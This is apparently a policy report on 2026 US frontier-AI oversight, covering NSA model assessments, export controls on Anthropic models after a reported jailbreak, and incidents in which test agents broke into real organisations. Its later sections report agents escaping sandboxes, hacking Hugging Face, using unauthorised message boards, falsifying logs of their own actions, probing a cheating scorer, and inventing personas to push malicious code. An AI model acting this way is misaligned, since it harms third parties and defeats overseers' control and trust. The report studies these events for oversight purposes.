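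This is an improvement on a developer's self-assessment because the NSA doesn't sell models and so has no commercial reason to inflate a score. Experts could also contradict a company that exaggerated, and a company would find it harder to rate a model just below its own warning level without being challenged.

However, the benefit goes mainly to those allowed to see the results. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to publish anything, even the names of covered models. Secrecy has a sound purpose, since a published test would help developers train their models specifically to pass it and might show attackers which abilities worry the NSA most. But a bank that hears a model is covered, or hears nothing, cannot check how the NSA reached its conclusion. Steven Tiell, in the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues,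 warned that Congress, states and infrastructure operators would have to act on assessments they could not verify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that a classified process gives officials some discretion to widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

The public would therefore be trusting the NSA instead of the company, and the NSA has interests of its own. It both breaks into foreign systems and defends American ones, so it may not want every flaw repaired at once. Jen Roberts, another Atlantic Council contributor, expects that mapping what models can do in an attack will give the United States a significant intelligence advantage. Tech Policy Press objects that being examined by the NSA is not the same as passing a safety review, because the agency may come to understand capabilities that the public does not.

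The order addresses the concern that developers exaggerate their models' dangers much better than the concern that they overlook them. The start of the process still depends on the company's own judgement, so a developer that underestimates its model may never submit it. The threshold is secret, which makes honest mistakes more likely. The order also doesn't require any test of safeguards or of whether a company can keep a model under control during development.

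### First assessments

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues for a mandatory scheme, because a voluntary one reaches the companies that already cooperate but leaves out a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. The essay concedes that drug-style approval suits AI badly in general, because a drug has a fixed formula while a model's behaviour depends on later training, its users and the systems connected to it. It argues that hacking is the exception, since a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't.

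That is true of a success, but a failure is less conclusive, and a licensing rule would have to rely on failures when clearing models for release. The argument about unwilling developers is stronger, though it applies mainly to American developers. Even a mandatory American rule would do little about an open-weight model that a Chinese company publishes abroad.

CSIS doubts that the order will change much, since the major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Those agreements also weaken the claim that developers won't take part in a voluntary scheme. Ferren expects American companies to participate, if only to avoid stricter rules. He considers the order an important first step because it could let defenders fix flaws before attackers get comparable tools.

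Frazier and Rozenshtein had defended the May draft on different grounds, arguing that without a settled procedure the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed with each case. The unexplained dispute over Glasswing's expansion that spring supports their argument. It justifies having a procedure, but this one has a secret threshold and undefined partners, so much of it is still open to case-by-case bargaining.

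The charge of favouritism is based on those gaps. In its "Chokepoint State" essay, Just Security argues that the White House and a few leading companies could restrict a covered model to chosen partners indefinitely, and that AI developers are the only group named to help the agencies design the rules. Crews and Melugin, writing from a free-market perspective in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, raise a related concern about the government's growing role in choosing partners. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) denies any intention of "picking winners and losers".

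Indefinite control seems less likely than favouritism in the order of access, because a developer earns far more from general release and may proceed with it at any time. If a bank gets a model 45 days before its competitors, it can repair its software first, and outsiders would not know why officials had preferred it. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would reduce this risk without revealing anything about the NSA's tests.

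Voluntary review could still become compulsory after the signing, as Sacks had feared. Companies might need a government assessment to win federal contracts, a requirement some officials had already proposed in May. Customers and insurers could also begin to expect one. Congress could make the finished benchmark binding, which would be much easier than inventing a test. Ropes & Gray (2026) thought the unpublished details would determine whether the order stayed collaborative or began to create "de facto compliance expectations".

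None of these routes was inevitable, and supporters of mandatory testing would welcome the last one. The government also had older powers that Section 3(c) did not affect. By 9 July the Congressional Research Service was advising Congress to consider the order alongside the administration's requirement that Anthropic suspend access to one of its models.

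## June to August 2026: export controls on Anthropic's models and approval in practice

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the suspension on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, and it lasted 18 days. Lutnick relied on export-control law rather than on the order.

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. In April the company had argued that no existing safeguards were strong enough to release such a model generally. By June it thought its own were strong enough, having doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

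Officials knew the launch was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who claimed that the company had notified the government several times and heard no objection. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had told Anthropic that the launch would be the first test case for the executive order. The order's voluntary framework did not exist yet, so it is unclear what Anthropic would have had to do to pass.

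AISI had also been testing Fable 5's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, as writing on launch day that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. The team got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours, and after two more days its jailbreak sometimes worked on tasks with several steps. Three days after the launch, Anthropic stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The statement was compatible with Davies's account but did not mention AISI's progress.

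### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to damage the launch. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites an unnamed Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which may explain the warning. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

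The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. and was given 90 minutes to take down both versions because of an unspecified national security threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m.

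The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. This included people in allied countries, non-citizens living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. His letter of 26 June listed them in an annex that he could change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model. The letter left Fable 5 under the original restrictions.

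On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both versions, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises the terms from a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with, and computing power. Such cooperation was optional under the executive order, but at least part of it was now a condition of Anthropic keeping its models on sale.

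### Conflicting grounds

Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, in an article reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both reports can be accurate if the letter named the kind of risk the regulation requires but gave no facts to show that the risk was real. Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specific details.

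Officials talked to reporters mostly about the jailbreak and Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything.

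Both sides may be describing the same conversation. Anthropic plainly thought the finding did not justify a recall, but it may still have been willing to fix the product. If the 90-minute deadline is accurate, Anthropic only had time to withdraw it, since the company did not train the filter that now blocks the technique until the following weeks.

Nolan writes that, according to Semafor's unnamed sources, the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak method, though it was unclear what evidence officials had. If correct, this suspicion would connect the jailbreak to the reason given in the letter. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

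Anthropic defended itself on technical grounds. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws in the demonstration as few, minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company's later account added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found them all, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

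If Anthropic reported its tests accurately, they are good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything new to attackers. They are weaker evidence about what a more determined person could have obtained by the same method. Officials believed that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic said it only got the model to answer requests in a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the safeguards block as a precaution.

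Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, who read it and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so their support is stronger evidence about the harm to defenders than about the jailbreak.

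Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be Anthropic's most persuasive support, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but the only public account of the researchers' view comes from Anthropic.

The repair is a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, that model could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the repair kept very little from attackers while causing more false alarms for ordinary programmers, but it was still worth having if officials were right that the technique could unlock much more.

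### What an "is informed" letter does

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports by publishing a list of goods, software and technology that need a licence for some destinations. Exporters check their products against this list. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that particular exports now need a licence.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military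 intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

Under the law, sending controlled technology abroad electronically is an export, and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", which is why the order applied to Anthropic's own staff. People who use Fable 5 send requests to a server and get answers back, but they never receive the model itself. In his letter, Lutnick nevertheless treated this access as a release of the technology.

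BIS had taken the opposite view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. It had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS lacked the power, though legislators sometimes also write bills to settle a doubt. The firm also objects that the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one. It adds that the letter applied to the whole world, although the military-intelligence rule names particular countries.

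A company that receives such a letter can apply for the licence or appeal within the Commerce Department. Going to court is harder because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review of federal agencies. Challengers therefore tend to argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made that argument in a suit asking a court to cancel the order. Even if such a suit has merit, an order that lasts 18 days can achieve its purpose before a judge rules.

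In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the act prescribes for emerging technologies. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. This question was central to Anthropic's defence, and the department could have answered it with its own test results.

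### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Export controls had caused trouble for security researchers before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export rules, added controls on "intrusion software". Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the controls as a member of an American expert group, recalls in a post for Luta Security that the wording was broad enough to cover reporting vulnerabilities, responding to break-ins and coordinating defences. A researcher who wanted to send a foreign software maker the details of a flaw might have needed a licence first, leaving the flaw unfixed in the meantime.

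Exemptions for defensive work took years to negotiate. Moussouris argues that the controls on Anthropic also harmed defenders without hindering attackers.

The comparison holds for the first two weeks of the order, when Glasswing's members lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Lutnick then restored it to some defenders, much faster than the Wassenaar countries had agreed their exemptions. Those exemptions covered kinds of work, so any researcher could rely on them, whereas Lutnick exempted organisations by name and published no standard by which a defender missing from his annex could qualify.

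### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the same day as the partial return, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. The company had planned an open launch but restricted it at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as not wanting such a process to become "the long-term default". But the company hoped that cooperating would lead to wider access within weeks.

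OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were participating. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) and other reports went further and described the partners as government-approved. OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether officials could reject partners or were only told their names.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites the report in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He adds that the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework for covered frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders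 did not know which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is important to AISI because its tests depend on early access to American models.

### Licensing in all but name

Conner's charge also had support on the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the website of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, claimed its author had predicted from the start that the voluntary order would produce an involuntary preapproval system.

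A requirement for government approval counts as licensing only if it bans unapproved releases, penalizes developers who ignore the ban, and lets an official lift it. The requirement must also apply to every model of a certain kind, or it is only an order against one company. Published criteria and a right of appeal make licensing fairer, but a system without them can still be licensing, even if it is secret and arbitrary.

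| Element | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ban without approval | Yes, from 12 June, on access by foreign nationals | None announced |
| Penalty | Criminal and civil penalties | None announced |
| Who cleared wider access | The commerce secretary | The administration, with no official named |
| Timing | After release | Before general release |
| Published rule for all developers | None | None |

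Anthropic's case literally meets most of the definition, since Lutnick's letter demanded an "individually-validated license". But it was a recall, because Anthropic had already released the model without needing legal permission. OpenAI's case looks more like advance approval, except that no law backed the request. The two cases are linked because OpenAI had seen a competitor's best product withdrawn in one evening.

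Neither case contains a general rule, but an administration official described one to Axios in June. The official said that existing models from other companies did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This is the best evidence for Conner's charge, but the source is anonymous, and only the unpublished framework could show whether the rule became policy.

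The administration answered that it had dealt with a particular danger. The executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, and Sacks said officials had acted "reluctantly" and wanted Fable 5 back on sale once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Another official called the controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. This defence is reasonable for an emergency recall if the emergency was real, but it does not cover GPT-5.6, because nobody had publicly reported a jailbreak of that model when officials asked OpenAI to hold it back.

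Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on 30 June, after the controls had been lifted, over which Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, could regain access to Mythos 5. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, attributes the pressure on developers to cooperate to the order's design. The benchmark is secret, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered, and officials help choose who gets early access. Reddy acknowledges that a developer could still decline and bet that officials would not escalate, but doing so was much riskier after June.

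By July, approval had become a practical condition of a broad release for these two companies. The arrangement fell a little short of a licensing system, which would set out what the next developer had to do. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called it "almost vibes-based". Neither company launched a model against a prior request to hold it back, so it is unclear how far officials would have gone to enforce one. Just Security had argued that courts would stop mandatory permits that lacked a basis in statute. Lutnick did cite a statute, but the Legion LegalTech suit was about whether it allowed what he did.

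### The dispute with the Pentagon

Some critics suspected that Lutnick's order was meant to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused contract terms that would have let the Defense Department use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it feared they would be used in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The department then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which affects its business with Pentagon contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Yet by April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos, according to press reports.

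The NSA's use of the model makes the designation look more like leverage in a contract dispute than a judgement that the product was unsafe. It is weaker evidence about the motive for the June export controls, which a different department imposed over a different complaint. Nolan reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the controls were "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security. Sacks denied any link between the controls and the Pentagon dispute.

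Several facts count against the idea that officials planned to punish Anthropic. The warning came from one of the company's own investors, officials had apparently let the launch go ahead three days earlier, and two weeks later they asked its main rival, OpenAI, to restrict a model. Lutnick also allowed Anthropic's models back fairly quickly. But Anthropic got an ultimatum after its launch, while OpenAI got a request before its own. Anthropic's worse treatment might reflect its bad relationship with officials, the reported jailbreak or Amodei's refusal to withdraw the model.

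Conner concedes that another administration might have acted similarly. His stronger point is that without published criteria, nobody can tell a security decision from a vindictive one. Anthropic was especially vulnerable because it had filed confidentially to go public, and investors would have to consider whether the government might switch off its products again. A company in that position has reason to give way even when it thinks officials are wrong. The executive order adds to the problem by letting the director of the NSA decide which models are covered, since the NSA is part of the department that was fighting Anthropic in court.

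### What a restriction buys

In July AISI estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had calculated in February, this lag meant the best models could complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open-weight models could. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early August and early November. It might take longer, because Epoch AI had put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend.

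Restricting an American model can therefore keep a given level of skill from attackers only until an open-weight model reaches it, and sometimes not even that long. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws in Amazon's report, so the restriction did nothing to keep those flaws from attackers.

The delay is still useful if defenders spend it repairing software, which was the reasoning behind Glasswing. Lutnick's original order undermined this by taking Mythos 5 away from the people doing the repairs. The arrangement of 26 June made more sense because it gave Mythos 5 to selected defenders and kept Fable 5 from the public. But it lasted only four days and left out foreign organisations, even though markets are interconnected and unrepaired software at a European bank is a problem for American banks too.

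The shutdown also did harm that lasted longer than 18 days. Australian supervisors had warned in the spring that a foreign government could withhold the tools their banks relied on, and the shutdown proved them right. European politicians responded by calling for models that Washington could not switch off. Building a competitive one takes years, but a foreign company can download a Chinese model the same day, and nobody can withdraw it. Anthropic does not monitor the use of such models, and users can remove any safeguards they have.

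## July to October 2026: break-ins by developers' own models and the duty to report them

The export controls on Anthropic were based on the fear that a dangerous model would reach the wrong customers. Events in July showed that models could also do damage before they had any customers. During internal tests, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found its models had broken into other organisations. Days later, Britain's AISI caught agents targeting strangers online during one of its tests.

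In all of these cases, the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally apply to customers so they could measure the models' full ability. Most of the dates below come from the organisations' own reports. The date of the announcement of Anthropic's fourth case comes from Reuters, and the date of AISI's comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
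|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier alerts | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic models | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three organisations) | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| AISI test runs | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before publication | 4 August |

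Once the two companies understood what had happened, they told the victims fairly quickly. OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day, and Anthropic took three days, including a weekend. Nearly all of the delay was in discovering the break-ins. Anthropic took about three months to discover the first of the April cases and about seven to discover the one from January. OpenAI took only nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in, but its staff had seen the agents misbehaving for weeks.

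### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. It had designed the test environment to keep the agents off the internet. On 8 July agents got out of it, and three days later they began breaking into Hugging Face.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. They also stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI did not name, and took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI also had to rebuild parts of its own research network. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of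 the research model.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their agents' activity, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two in response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible.

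The first signs had come in May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents in training reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and at about that time an OpenAI team noticed the access and saw agents leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to another message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

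On 5 July, after an internal system crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, reported a flaw to the software's maker, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered, although their own responders had identified a message board in June. Whether OpenAI "knew" therefore depends on whose knowledge counts, which is a problem for any rule whose deadline runs from when a developer becomes aware of an incident. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings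 and failed to act on them.

The delay may have made the agents' behavior worse. The research model was in training during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and it could have learned that both were useful. On 19 July, agents from a second unreleased model, from the same family as the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems using material that earlier agents had left there.

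### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, to study the agents' behaviour. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also appeared on 26 August. It describes six days at OpenAI's offices, extended from a planned two after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

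They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also interviewed nine researchers. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded from this that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

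Around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks but carried on. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Every falsification the investigators found was small and easy to spot. They found no sign of larger ones but couldn't rule them out, which is a problem because the transcripts are the main evidence.

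Three people could not read all the material, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues warn that this analysis contained mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. The headline numbers are probably reliable because they are simple counts, but conclusions about what the agents were trying to do deserve more caution.

The two reports differ most on the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. In this account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Studying how cheating is detected is closer to evading oversight than looking for answers, which is cheating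 on a test. Neither explanation requires malice, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's own technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

The reports also give different impressions of how unusual the episode was. OpenAI called it an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Several researchers told the outside investigators that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out some questions, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

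OpenAI had limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the signs in May, the quality of the company's own inquiry or its planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues did not see or check OpenAI's report before publication. Their work therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but the account of what the staff knew comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI's admission that it missed warnings is credible, because a company has little reason to invent them, but an outsider can't tell whether there were others. The security firm CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI, but OpenAI had hired it to assist its lawyers.

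OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a difficult investigation would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would need investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators got interviews and most of the transcripts, but the model's training was outside their remit. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible to its own researchers too.

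### Anthropic's break-ins and its second explanation

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found, all in test environments built by Irregular, the private evaluator. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

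In the case Anthropic considered the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

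In July Anthropic described these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, because the models had believed the targets were part of the exercise. It also found it somewhat reassuring that the research model had decided to stop.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It now thought that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. To test this, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, restarted in the same way, usually continued the attack, so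 its original decision to stop may have been luck.

The later account also mentioned that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July post had left out.

Anthropic built a simulated exercise around the same kind of temptation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the test can't show how they would act against a real company. One of Anthropic's new monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the argument that the environment was simulated.

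The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's July search had missed a set of runs with internet access, and the company found them only while collecting transcripts for METR, before METR's outside investigation had begun. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, which is broader access than it had at OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a METR report on Anthropic published on 5 November covered the company's use of AI to speed up its research and was separate from the hacking inquiry.

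### AISI's 122 runs

AISI, the institute that governments had relied on to check the companies, then had an incident of its own. In late July it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

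Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. A single agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and it left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The runs therefore weren't independent, and the figures can't be read as rates of misbehaviour.

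The test conditions also limit what the result shows. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them what not to do with it. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not solve the task by permitted means. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation. As at Anthropic, it is unclear how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

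Security staff noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. It acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with older models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved. AISI has no product to sell, so commercial pressure can't be the only reason testers lost track of their agents.

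### From exaggeration to control

Until July, most critics had accused developers of overstating what their models could do. The Hugging Face break-in weakened that charge. AISI's ranges had no defenders, whereas Hugging Face was a working company with a security team. The team shut the agents out on 13 July, after they had got deep into the company's systems. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence of exceptional skill because, by the company's account, its models used only basic techniques.

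The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators still wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new tools. That seems unlikely, because Hugging Face went public about its break-in before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. OpenAI's disclosures also gave California material for the lawsuit it filed in November.

The main doubt became whether developers could keep track of their own models. A company may sincerely report that a risk is contained and be wrong. If anyone had asked Anthropic in June whether its test environments were sealed, it would have mistakenly said yes. Outsiders can't check such a claim by testing the finished product, because the evidence is in logs that only the developer holds. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents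 become more capable.

Both developers pointed out that the safeguards on their commercial products would have caught most of this behaviour. This means they ran some of their most capable models, including unreleased ones, with weaker safeguards than the versions they sold.

### What the rules left out

California's SB 53 fit these cases poorly. They did not count as loss of control under the law because nobody died or was injured. The clause on models that deceive their developer requires no injury, but it exempts tests designed to bring out deception. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so that exemption may not cover the records that OpenAI's agents falsified. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it is debatable whether such small falsifications met that standard. The law did not cover AISI, which is a foreign government body rather than a developer.

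Data-breach laws were of limited help. The EU's general data protection rules, for example, require the organisation responsible for personal data to notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The victims of the break-ins by Anthropic's models had not noticed them, so they could not report them. June's federal executive order had no rule for incidents during development.

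A shorter deadline would have changed little. SB 53 allows 15 days, and OpenAI and Anthropic (in its July disclosure) both disclosed the break-ins well within 15 days of recognising them. A duty to report near misses would have made more difference. If OpenAI had been required to tell a regulator in late June that agents in a hacking test had got past its controls, someone outside the company could have asked, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, why the test was still running. Anthropic had noticed nothing, so only a duty to monitor its tests or review the records would have helped in its case.

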